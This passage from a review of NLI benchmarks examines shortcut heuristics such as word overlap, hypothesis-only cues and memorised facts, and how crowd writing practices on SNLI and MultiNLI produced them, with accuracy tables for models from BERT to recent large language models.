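|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
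| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

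The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. To keep the three separate, the researchers excluded subsequence and constituent examples from the lexical overlap set, and constituent examples from the subsequence set.

A program generated the sentences from templates. For example, "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]", followed by "The [noun 2] [verb]", produces "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has five templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 examples, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailments.

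Templates also let the researchers rule out other explanations for a model's errors. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Some examples depend on a verb's grammar. "Believed", for instance, can take either a person or a whole clause. For these examples, the researchers used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each relevant construction.

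HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge, but a reader might well assume not. If a model was trained on three labels, its "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as non-entailment. Guessing scores 50%.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI: BERT; Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes words in sequence; and SPINN, which uses a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The table gives their accuracies in percent.

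| | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI test set | 72 | 77 | 67 | 84 |
| **HANS, entailed** | | | | |
| Lexical overlap | 99 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| Subsequence | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| Constituent | 97 | 99 | 93 | 98 |
| **HANS, not entailed** | | | | |
| Lexical overlap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Constituent | 3 | 1 | 11 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. BERT got every example wrong where the subject and object swap places. Its average over the six parts of HANS is still about 55%, which looks like guessing even though BERT gives nearly the same answer throughout. HANS results are therefore only informative if the entailment and non-entailment halves are reported separately.

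People find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they make different mistakes than models do. The 95 crowd workers who passed the attention checks averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed (75%) and non-entailed (77%) examples, so they probably weren't relying on overlap.

### Where the heuristic comes from

The MultiNLI training set contains little evidence against the lexical overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation. All 2,419 pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set. A model can thus fail on nearly all examples of a kind that is skewed in its training data, even when that kind is a tiny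 part of the corpus.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, BERT and ESIM reached about 100% on every part of HANS, though they may have partly memorised the templates. In another experiment, the researchers left some templates out of the added data and tested the models on those. BERT got 84% on non-entailed sentences beginning with adverbs like "probably", but 0% on entailed passives such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". The added data still contained non-entailed passives, and BERT seems to have learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

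Zhang and Pavlick instead increased the skew. They took Llama 2 7B models trained on varying amounts of MultiNLI and trained them further on pairs in which every entailed hypothesis used only premise words and no other hypothesis did. Accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap examples fell towards zero. Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT was not biased towards either label before it was trained on NLI examples, but that a few examples were enough to bias it towards entailment. Balancing the overlap of those examples across labels partly prevented this bias. These results suggest that the training pairs are the main cause.

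### What HANS leaves out

Every hypothesis in HANS consists entirely of premise words, so the test can't show what happens when the overlap is partial. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI, tested it on the whole of SNLI, and sorted the results by the share of hypothesis words found in the premise:

| Overlap | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% |
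| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Above 0 to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

The strong bias towards entailment appears only at full overlap. When the hypothesis has just one or two new words, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rises from 13% to 83%. The 13% figure may be partly due to wrong labels, since fully overlapping non-entailments are so rare in SNLI that a few mislabelled entailments would make up a noticeable share of them.

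BERT also labels many true entailments as non-entailment when the hypothesis shares few words with the premise. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias. Part of it may arise because these pairs are harder, since they depend on synonyms and paraphrase. In one SNLI example, young people playing poker at a table become "Youthful Human beings" around "a flat surface". Still, the reverse bias affects a much wider range of overlap than the bias that HANS targets, and a corpus builder should check both low-overlap and high-overlap pairs.

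### How later models do on HANS

The 2019 scores come from models that few people would now choose, but small models trained on MultiNLI still fail in the same way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailed lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent examples. The standard deviation of the first figure across three training runs was almost 10 points, so a single run gives little information.

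Large language models that answer from a prompt do much better. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, tested three of them, first with instructions only and then with three worked examples from MultiNLI in the prompt:

| Model | MultiNLI, no examples | HANS, no examples | MultiNLI, three examples | HANS, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
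| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 65.5% | 75.9% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6% | 73.7% | 84.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 76.2% | 88.6% | 79.8% |

Guessing gets 50% on HANS but only 33% on MultiNLI, so the gap between the two tests is larger than it looks. Qwen3-235B's best result has about 60% fewer errors than guessing on HANS, compared with 83% fewer on MultiNLI. These figures come from overall accuracies, so they don't show whether the remaining errors are mostly false entailments. Newer, stronger models are now available and may well do better.

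Madaan and colleagues found the same effects of size and worked examples in base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. Hardly any of the HANS text appeared in the training data they checked, so memorisation of test items is unlikely to explain the results. Very small models still do poorly. Gemma 3 1B, for example, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

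Training on MultiNLI can still produce the word-overlap heuristic in newer model families. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model and a Qwen model trained on a small part of MultiNLI scored 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailed half of HANS, which is worse than guessing. A training method designed to discourage such shortcuts raised the scores to 47.5% and 50.3%.

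Stronger models show signs of a milder bias. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with more than 80% overlap and equal numbers of each label. It answered "entailment" for 43.1% of them and "neutral" for only 21.4%. On pairs with less than 20% overlap, it leaned slightly towards "neutral", at 37.2%. MultiNLI's debatable labels could account for some of this, but a test with a strong link between overlap and label would probably make even a model like this look better than it is.

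HANS is now most useful to corpus builders as a check on training data. They train a standard model on the new corpus and look at its score on the non-entailed half of HANS. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used HANS as one such check between rounds of writing.

### Whether a few added examples cure the heuristic

Adding 30,000 template sentences teaches a model about those templates. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) asked whether far fewer, more natural examples would be enough. If BERT represents enough grammar but hasn't learned to use it for inference, a few examples of one construction should help with others too. If it doesn't represent enough grammar, it will need many examples of each.

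Their most effective method swaps the subject and object of a MultiNLI hypothesis. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes the premise, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" becomes the hypothesis, and the label is neutral. Some of these labels are wrong. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MultiNLI and trained BERT 15 times on each version.

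Accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap examples rose from 28% to 46%, 71% and then 73% as more pairs were added to the training set, while accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. Almost all of the improvement came from the first 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training set. The improvement also extended to constructions absent from the added data. For premises with relative clauses, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", accuracy on non-entailed examples rose from 33% to 83%.

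But BERT also began to reject more of the true entailments. The average of the two halves shows how much it really improved at telling them apart:

| Heuristic | Entailed, before → after | Not entailed, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96% → 77% | 28% → 73% | 62% → 75% |
| Subsequence | 99% → 85% | 5% → 23% | 52% → 54% |
| Constituent | 99% → 97% | 13% → 18% | 56% → 57.5% |

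The "after" figures are for 1,215 added pairs. BERT did improve on lexical overlap, but by less than the rise from 28% to 73% suggests. On subsequences, it mostly just answered "non-entailment" more often. Passives remained a problem even within lexical overlap, where BERT got only 13% of the non-entailed ones right.

So targeted examples take little effort and reduce a model's reliance on the overlap heuristic, but they don't eliminate it. They are worth adding to training data if the builder knows which constructions matter, and the builder should check accuracy on true entailments afterwards. They don't change the original test pairs, where overlap still predicts the label as well as before.

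### Training a classifier on overlap alone

To find out how much overlap gives away in a particular corpus, the builder can train a classifier whose only input is the overlap rate. A simple version needs no neural network:

1. Compute the share of hypothesis words found in the premise for every pair.
2. Split the corpus into a training part and a test part, keeping all hypotheses for the same premise together.
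3. Sort the training pairs into bins, with separate bins for full overlap and no overlap, and note the most common label in each.
4. Predict that label for every test pair in the same bin, and subtract the majority baseline from the resulting accuracy.

Sorting examples into bins by word overlap is better than assuming that more overlap always means entailment, because contradictions can also share many words with their premises. In IndoNLI, for example, neutral hypotheses have the least overlap, whether laypeople or experts wrote them.

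The builder should report the mix of labels in each bin as well as the overall margin, because a cue can be nearly perfect in one bin and still barely raise overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier for SNLI has only two bins, full overlap and everything else. With balanced labels, the containment figures imply an accuracy of about 36%, only three points above the baseline, because just 3% of pairs are in the full-overlap bin. Yet about 96% of the pairs in that bin are entailments, and BERT fails badly on counterexamples with full overlap.

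The overlap test can reveal a problem that a hypothesis-only test misses. *SEA-NLI* reports low hypothesis-only scores, but it also reports results for a fixed rule that uses the Jaccard index to label high-overlap pairs as entailment, medium-overlap pairs as contradiction and low-overlap pairs as neutral. On the corpus's normal set, this rule achieved an F1 score of 54%, where random guessing would get about 33%. Filtering had lowered the rule's score by only three points, from 57%. The rule scored 40% on a harder set, but that set has unequal numbers of each label, so interpreting the score requires a majority baseline for the same pairs.

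## What the cues mean for the models

Hypothesis-only and overlap-only classifiers don't show whether an ordinary model uses the cues when it gets both sentences. It might rely on the cues, ignore them, or use them only when the premise is hard to interpret. Researchers have to test the model itself to find out.

### The easy and hard split

Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only fastText classifier on the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets, and called a pair easy if the classifier guessed its label and hard if it didn't. About two thirds of the SNLI pairs and a little over half of the MultiNLI pairs were easy. They then trained Decomposable Attention, ESIM and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN) on the full training data and scored them separately on the easy and hard pairs. DIIN was the most accurate of the three.

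| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The models score 21 to 30 points lower on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, and the results on the mismatched half of MultiNLI are much the same. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts and owe most of their success to the easy pairs. The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because two thirds of the SNLI pairs are easy, so a model that did equally well on both parts would also get two thirds of its correct answers from the easy pairs. DIIN gets about 72% of its correct answers from them.

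fastText mislabels every hard pair by definition, so a model that always agreed with it would score 0% on them. Random guessing would score about 33%. DIIN's 72.7% means that it usually uses something better than the cues fastText found. That could be the meaning of the premise, or a cue that fastText can't detect, such as word overlap.

Many of the hard pairs also have cues that point to the wrong label, such as "nobody" in an entailed hypothesis. A model that gives such words some weight will therefore score lower on the hard part, and higher on the easy part, than it would on pairs with no cues. The gap between the two parts is evidence that cues affect the models, but it is larger than the drop in accuracy that removing the cues would cause.

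### Other reasons why hard pairs are hard

Debatable labels tend to end up in the hard part. If 10% of the labels in the SNLI test set were debatable, and fastText did no better than chance on those pairs, two thirds of them would count as hard. Debatable pairs would then make up 20% of the hard part but only 5% of the easy part. A model that used no cues, got half of the debatable pairs right and made no other mistakes would score 97.5% on the easy part and 90% on the hard part.

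The easy pairs may also contain simpler inferences. In SNLI, the word "animal" is a cue for entailment because writers often replaced "dog" with "animal". But a dog is an animal, and a model that has seen this inference many times in training should get it right. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that easy pairs contain such genuine inferences. A hard entailment is more likely to depend on something unusual, and a model could miss it for that reason alone. Because the easy and hard sets contain different sentences, comparing a model's accuracy on them can't show whether it relies on cues or finds the easy inferences simpler.

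### Keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise

A more direct test is to keep the hypothesis and edit the premise until the label changes. A model that relies on the hypothesis should keep predicting the original label. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran this test in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis contradicts it by saying she is riding the ox in a desert. They rewrote the premise so that the ox carries her through the Sahara, which changes the label to entailment.

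They edited 300 SNLI test pairs this way, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. To find pairs likely to contain cues, they chose ones that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly. One researcher wrote the edits and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers (kappa 0.78). They then tested a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs:

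| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, far more than a model that didn't use the premise could get. As a control, the bag-of-words model was given both sentences and scored 16%, so the edits hadn't introduced obvious new word cues. RoBERTa got about 75% right on another 300 edited examples from a related task, which is to predict whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

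But the same model scored 91% on the unedited SNLI test set, so the old hypotheses still seem to influence its predictions. The lowest score, 42%, is for neutral hypotheses that became entailments. Neutral hypotheses often contain invented details, and RoBERTa may have learned to avoid predicting entailment when such details appear, even if the premise confirms them. With only 50 pairs in each cell, though, a result can easily be off by ten points. The study also covers just one model, and hand-written edits may state the deciding fact more plainly than captions usually do.

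In a larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) used random premises instead of careful edits. They took all the development pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another pair. The two sentences should then be unrelated and the answer neutral, so they counted how often the model changed its answer. Twelve models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers in only 47% to 82% of cases. DeBERTa-large, which scored 91.3% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, kept its answer for 31% of the mismatched ones.

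This result looks much worse for the models than the results with edited premises did. One reason may be that MultiNLI contains hardly any pairs in which the premise and hypothesis are unrelated, because its writers wrote every hypothesis with the premise in front of them. Models trained on it may therefore not learn how to label such pairs. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs, labeled neutral, to the training data, T5-large changed 99.7% of its answers, up from 71.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 89.3%.

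On RTE, by contrast, the models changed 97% to 100% of their answers. RTE has only two labels, so the test covers only pairs that a model had labeled as entailments. A model that only counts shared words would pass, because random sentences share few words. Elazar and colleagues warn that a model can score high on their test and still rely heavily on word overlap.

They had to leave SNLI out because only 70% of the 50 mismatched pairs they checked by hand were neutral. SNLI annotators assume that both sentences describe the same photo, so they treat a sentence about a man at a chalkboard as contradicting one about a person hiking over rough ground. Anyone who reuses this test should first check a sample of the new pairs.

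### Models that answer from memory

People often prompt large language models to do NLI without training them on the corpus. The prompt describes the task and may include a few worked examples, but these are too few to teach a model that "nobody" goes with contradiction. The model can still answer without the premise if it learned during pretraining that the hypothesis is true.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested for this with LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. Their main test set, Levy/Holt, consists of short sentences about the same two things, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The experiment had three steps:

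1. They asked each model, without giving it the premise, whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown.
2. They replaced what the premise states with a random alternative, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", so that it no longer entailed the hypothesis.
3. They compared how often the model still answered "entailment" when it treated the hypothesis as a known fact and when it didn't.

GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41% of the familiar hypotheses and 19% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. About 10% of the new premises did entail the hypothesis, which could account for some of the supposed errors but not most. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its error rates only slightly, to 39% and 18%.

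Names seem to trigger recall of memorised text. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the same inference holds for any other country and food. Yet when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with others of the same type, the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92% to 67% with rare names and 55% with common ones.

How much this matters for a test score depends on whether memory happens to agree with the labels. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that simply knows the second sentence is true gets the pair right. If the two sentences change places, the hypothesis is still true but no longer follows, since a company can own something it didn't buy. McKenna and colleagues scored the two kinds of pairs separately, on a scale where guessing gets 0 and perfect performance gets 100:

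| Model | Levy/Holt, memory agrees with label | Levy/Holt, memory disagrees | RTE, memory agrees | RTE, memory disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

The RTE columns use the pairs from the first challenge. PaLM's small drop there shows that the effect varies a lot between test sets, even for the same model. GPT-4 also did worse when memory and label disagreed. These models are now old, so the figures don't show how strong the effect is in current models, but the experiment is easy to repeat with a new one.

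They also found that the models more readily accepted an entailment if the premise used wording that was rarer in ordinary text than the hypothesis's wording. This preference often leads to the right answer, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". With random premises and the names hidden, however, it made the models 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment.

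### Cues from the corpus and preferences from pretraining

Answering from memory looks like answering from hypothesis cues because the model neglects the premise in both cases, but the causes differ. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the preference for familiar facts to pretraining, and the learning of dataset artifacts to training on the dataset. McKenna and colleagues have good evidence that the preference comes from pretraining, because LLaMA and PaLM showed it without any further training.

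A corpus builder therefore needs separate checks and remedies for writers' habits and for facts that models learned in pretraining. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the corpus detects the habits. To detect the effect of pretraining, the builder can give the bare hypotheses to a model that hasn't been trained on the corpus, ask which are true, and see whether its answers predict the labels. Balancing words like "not" across the labels won't change what a model learned in pretraining. The builder can instead spread well-known facts evenly across the labels, or write about invented people and places. SNLI is probably less exposed to this problem than most corpora, because a model can't have learned from the internet whether an unnamed man in a photo is asleep. Corpora based on news, encyclopaedias or science are more exposed.

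A prompted model can have both problems. The original T5 models, for example, had already trained on GLUE, which includes MultiNLI, before Elazar and colleagues prompted them. The training history of commercial models is usually unknown. GPT-3 changed its answer for 93% of the mismatched MultiNLI pairs when it had only instructions, but for 62% when the prompt also contained nine worked examples, even though the examples improved its ordinary accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised part of the benchmark. Memorisation alone wouldn't explain why it did so well on the mismatched pairs without examples, unless the examples helped it recognise the benchmark. Adding mismatched pairs to T5-large's training data didn't lower its accuracy, but adding them to GPT-3's prompt did. In a comparison with three sets of examples, GPT-3 changed 77% of its answers instead of 66%,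 but its accuracy fell from 77% to 66%.

### Several biases in one item

Sun and colleagues asked what happens when several features of a pair all favour the same wrong answer. They first looked for features that made GPT-5.1 lean towards one label on balanced sets of examples. They then chose five that favour entailment:

- The hypothesis is more than five words shorter than the premise.
- One of the sentences contains a speculative word, such as "might".
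- The word overlap is above 80%.
- The sentences are very similar in meaning, according to an automatic measure.
- The premise gives a person a mostly male occupation and the hypothesis calls that person "he".

A program filled templates with 30 unisex names, 87 occupations, six speculative words and 200 pairs of verb phrases. GPT-4o had drafted the verb phrases, and three of the researchers checked them. The result was 6,000 items, with equal numbers of each label, that have all five features. A second set of 6,000 has a random three of the five. The table gives the accuracy of four models on both sets, first when they answer directly and then when they reason at length before answering:

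| Model | Three biases, direct | Three biases, with reasoning | Five biases, direct | Five biases, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

These are poor scores for models of this quality, and the errors lean towards entailment. But the neutral items, a third of the test, have a questionable label. In an entailment item, the premise says that Morgan is a plumber and that "he" builds furniture, and the hypothesis is that "he might build furniture". The neutral template leaves "he" out of the premise, so nothing reveals Morgan's gender. Sun and colleagues label the hypothesis neutral because Morgan could be a woman, but many readers would take "he" to mean Morgan and answer "entailment".

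If a model got every neutral item "wrong" in this way and everything else right, it would score 67%. All four models scored below that on the five-bias set, so they must also have got some non-neutral items wrong. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 must have made such mistakes on at least 3% of all items, and Qwen3 on at least 13%. The disputed label could still account for most of the errors. It also complicates the comparison between the two sets, since the occupation-and-pronoun feature appears in all the five-bias items but only some of the three-bias ones. The study is good evidence that biases can add up, but the headline scores probably overstate the effect.

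A smaller experiment used SNLI pairs with two opposing biases. High similarity in meaning favours entailment, while low word overlap favours neutral. Gemma 3 27B scored 74.3% on these pairs, slightly higher than on pairs with only one of the biases (73.6% and 71.5%). The biases seem to partly cancel out.

### How well newer models do on the standard corpora

Qwen3-235B scored 88.6% on MultiNLI with three worked examples, slightly below the 91.3% of DeBERTa-large, a far smaller and older model trained on the corpus. Through training, a model learns both how MultiNLI's annotators distinguish the labels and the corpus's cues, so DeBERTa-large's lead is no evidence that it is better at inference.

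The same was true of smaller language models in *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025). Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B scored up to 20 points below models trained on NLI data. *MERGE* mainly tests whether models give consistent answers to nearly identical pairs. A program made at least 20 variants of each pair by replacing a word shared by premise and hypothesis, such as "girl", with another word that fits both sentences and leaves the inference and label unchanged. The researchers kept the original cues on purpose, and a hypothesis-only classifier still scored 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MultiNLI ones.

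Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that models generalise poorly, because most of them match their original accuracy only if a pair counts as solved when about half of its variants are right. This is a harsh reading, because even a model that is as accurate on the variants as on the originals would score below its original accuracy at some threshold, unless it got each pair's variants all right or all wrong. Their more informative finding is that when a model labelled the original pair correctly, it also labelled 97% of the variants correctly. Models trained on these corpora are thus fairly stable when someone swaps a word and leaves everything else, including the cues, unchanged.

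Models have more room for improvement on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model. Madaan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models in 2024. The best scored 80% to 90% on some of the other benchmarks, but none exceeded 70% on ANLI's hardest round. As on HANS, worked examples helped. A single example improved the results greatly, and the benefit levelled off at around ten. Much stronger models have come out since, so 70% is no longer a reliable estimate of what the best models can score.

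### Test items in the training data

All these corpora are public, so a model may have seen the test items during pretraining. Researchers usually check for this by looking for text that occurs in both the test and the training data. Madaan and colleagues marked a test item as contaminated according to how much of it consisted of eight-token sequences found in the training data. Under a loose definition, large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI counted as contaminated, but accuracy on the uncontaminated part was practically the same as on the whole test.

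The result is weaker than it looks because it comes from only two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained by the researchers who tested them. The smaller model never scored above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS, so there was no success that contamination could explain. The larger model's results are evidence, but only about its own training data.

Most matches come from the premises, which corpus builders usually took from existing texts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of the language model OLMo. They found the premises of 72% and 71% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds, which use Wikipedia passages, and 21% of the MultiNLI premises, but only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses from either corpus. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) had already reported similar results for C4, a large collection of web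 text, with matches for almost no ANLI hypotheses but 5.2% of those from RTE.

Having seen a premise in training doesn't give a model the label, because the model would also have to memorize the hypothesis and its label. Familiar premises could still help indirectly. A model trained on a Wikipedia article may be able to tell from memory whether a hypothesis based on it is true, which is the problem McKenna and colleagues found.

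Talman and Chatzikyriakidis investigated why models keep more of their accuracy on MultiNLI than on ANLI when the text is corrupted. In their stricter tests, models could reconstruct missing words about as often for ANLI as for MultiNLI. This suggests that the difference does not come from models having memorised more of MultiNLI, the older and more widely distributed corpus. Cues that survive the corruption remain a possible explanation. Tests like these cannot rule out contamination in a model whose training data are secret, so a builder who needs certainty has to keep the test set private.

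### What a high score can still show

Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, argue that a test can only provide evidence of understanding, not define it, and that the tester should spell out the conditions under which it does so. For SNLI, those conditions include short captions, a shared scene and hypotheses written to fit a given label. A high score is good evidence that a model can handle more pairs of that kind. Before taking it as evidence of inference in general, one would want the model to do well on hard pairs, edited premises and pairs where its memory conflicts with the label.

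Standard scores still separate large models from small ones. They also rose fairly steadily while Madaan and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model, so a developer could use them to check whether training is progressing. They were much less useful for their 8-billion-parameter model, whose scores fluctuated around chance.

When models score high, label quality limits what accuracy can measure. Madaan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each of about 1,500 SNLI pairs and 1,500 MultiNLI pairs. These pairs are harder than average, and the most popular label differed from the official one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. When the researchers scored Llama 3.1 405B against the most popular labels, its accuracy on the MultiNLI pairs rose from 64% to 70%. For one pair about annexing Cuba, 69 people chose contradiction and 31 chose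 neutral, so a model could reasonably answer "neutral".

Such data also make it possible to measure how closely a model's probabilities for the three labels match the share of people who chose each one. Larger models came closer to the human distribution, but none came as close as a second group of people did. Unlike accuracy, this measure gives no credit for a confident prediction on a pair that people label differently.

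## How the writing task produces the cues

SNLI's crowd writers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, one for each label. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so faster writers earn more per hour. Bowman and colleagues observed that the hypotheses tended to be as short as possible while still allowing a clear judgment, mostly around seven words. The quickest way to write all three is to have a method for each label that works on almost any caption, and the telltale words suggest that many writers did this.

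### A shortcut for each label

The methods are visible even in the five pairs that Bowman and colleagues picked at random to illustrate the corpus. The entailment for "A soccer game with multiple males playing" is "Some men are playing a sport". The neutral hypothesis for a smiling woman in a costume describes a happy woman in a fairy costume. The contradiction for a man inspecting a uniform is "The man is sleeping".

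The safest way to write an entailment is to leave out detail. Gururangan and colleagues found that writers replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". They also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and references to men and women with "people" or "humans". MultiNLI's premises are far more varied, but its strongest cues for entailment are also vague words: "some", "something", "sometimes" and "various".

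Writers created neutral hypotheses by adding details. They described people as tall or sad, called things first or favorite, or gave a purpose or a cause. The word "because" appears in 4.1% of MultiNLI's neutral hypotheses.

For contradictions, writers either denied the premise or named something incompatible with it. Sleeping is the easiest choice because it rules out nearly every activity in a photo. Of the ten words that Poliak and colleagues listed as most indicative of contradiction, three are forms of "sleep" and four others ("nobody", "no", "alone", "empty") remove the people or deny the scene. "Naked" contradicts any description of clothes, and "cat" is probably common because so many photos show dogs. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) noticed in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences* that when a caption gave someone's race or nationality, some writers substituted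 a different one.

The table shows some of the words that Proebsting and Poliak found in 133,629 SNLI training pairs using their 80% threshold. They counted capitalised words separately.

| Label | Shortcut | Word | Share under this label | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | vaguer noun | Humans | 95% | 128 |
| Entailment | vaguer number | least | 92% | 78 |
| Entailment | vaguer action | activity | 83% | 47 |
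| Neutral | added quality | tall | 85% | 418 |
| Neutral | added feeling | sad | 81% | 322 |
| Neutral | superlative | favorite | 88% | 180 |
| Neutral | added occasion | birthday | 83% | 227 |
| Contradiction | incompatible state | sleeping | 84% | 1,747 |
| Contradiction | denial | Nobody | 93% | 592 |
| Contradiction | different place | couch | 81% | 477 |
| Contradiction | different animal | cats | 89% | 199 |

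Such words are much more common for some labels than for others. The ten most frequent words above the 80% threshold occur 4,428 times in total for contradiction, 2,345 for neutral and only 422 for entailment. The likely reason is that "sleeping" can contradict almost any caption, whereas "instrument" is only useful if the caption mentions a guitar or something similar. Someone who checks a new corpus for telltale words will therefore find the contradictions first, but this doesn't mean the entailments are free of cues. "Outdoors" is one of SNLI's best cues for entailment by PMI, yet it isn't in the top ten here.

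### Length

Leaving out details shortens a hypothesis and adding them lengthens it, so length is a cue too. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with at most 5 are entailments. Both shares would be about a third if length were unrelated to the label.

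Gururangan and colleagues suggest that writers made many entailments by deleting words from the premise. But deletion alone can't explain most of the pattern, since few of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of premise words. More often, writers must have both shortened the caption and swapped in a vaguer word, as with the soccer game. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI, possibly because its genres differ so much.

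### Stereotypes as a source of detail

To write a neutral hypothesis about a stranger in a photo, the writer has to guess, and people often guess by stereotype. Rudinger and colleagues looked for this in SNLI by calculating the PMI between words in the premise and words in the hypothesis. In neutral pairs, the hypothesis words most closely associated with "women" in the premise included "actresses", "gossip" and "husbands", while those for "men" included "lumberjacks", "supervisors" and "engineers". Gender stereotypes looked strongest under the neutral label, and Rudinger and colleagues suggest that asking writers for something that might be true encourages stereotyping.

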